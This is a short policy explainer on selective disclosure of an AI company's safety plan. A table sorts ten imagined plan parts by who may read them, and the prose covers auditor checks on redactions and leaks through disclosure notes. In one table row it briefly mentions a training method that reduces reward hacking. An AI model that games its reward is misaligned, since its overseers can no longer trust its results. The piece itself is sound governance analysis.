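A company can choose who sees each part of its safety plan, rather than keeping the whole plan secret or publishing all of it. The table sorts ten parts of an imagined plan by who should read them, and gives a note the company could publish about each.

| Part of the plan | Who sees it | Reason | Public note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release, and on what evidence | Public | Outsiders need to know who is responsible, and thieves gain little | "Nothing withheld." |
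| The conditions for pausing development | Public | Nobody can hold the company to a secret promise | "Nothing withheld." |
| The estimated chance of a serious accident, with the reasoning | Public | Other people bear most of the risk, and a court could probably get the estimate anyway | "Nothing withheld." |
| What the company would do if a rival were ahead | Public | It affects people who would otherwise have no chance to object | "Nothing withheld." |
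| A training method that reduces reward hacking | Auditor only | Rivals could use it to improve their products | "We withheld one method. Our auditor has tested it and gives its failure rate." |
| Objections from named employees | Auditor only | Staff may stop objecting if everyone can read their names | "Eleven employees objected. The auditor summarises their reasons." |
| Test questions about biological weapons, with the model's answers | Government only | The answers could help someone build a weapon | "We withheld 140 questions. A government laboratory has checked them." |
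| Signs that foreign spies are approaching staff | Government only | The spies would learn what the company has noticed | "A security annex goes to the government." |
| Gaps in the security of a data centre | Delayed until the company fixes them | Thieves could use them now | "We describe security gaps after fixing them. The government tracks any that remain." |
| Safety experiments that failed | Delayed for six months | Rivals gain less from old results, and other researchers can still learn from them | "We will publish nine failed experiments on 1 July." |

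Some of these choices are debatable. A specialist nonprofit could check the biological questions instead of a government laboratory, as SecureBio is already doing for the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A company might also object to publishing what it would do if a rival were ahead, because the rival could plan around it. The company could withhold operational details, but withholding whether it would drop its safeguards would make the public part of the plan badly misleading.

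The auditor should read all ten parts, except where the law forbids it, and say whether the redactions would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk. If they would, the company should publish enough to correct that view. For example, it could keep the training method secret but would have to reveal that the method fails in one test out of five. The auditor should also check the items withheld until a problem is fixed, so that they aren't withheld permanently.

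The notes can give information away. If the company mentions a security annex only in years when it has found spies, the spies will notice. It could avoid this by sending the government an annex with every plan, even when there is nothing to put in it.
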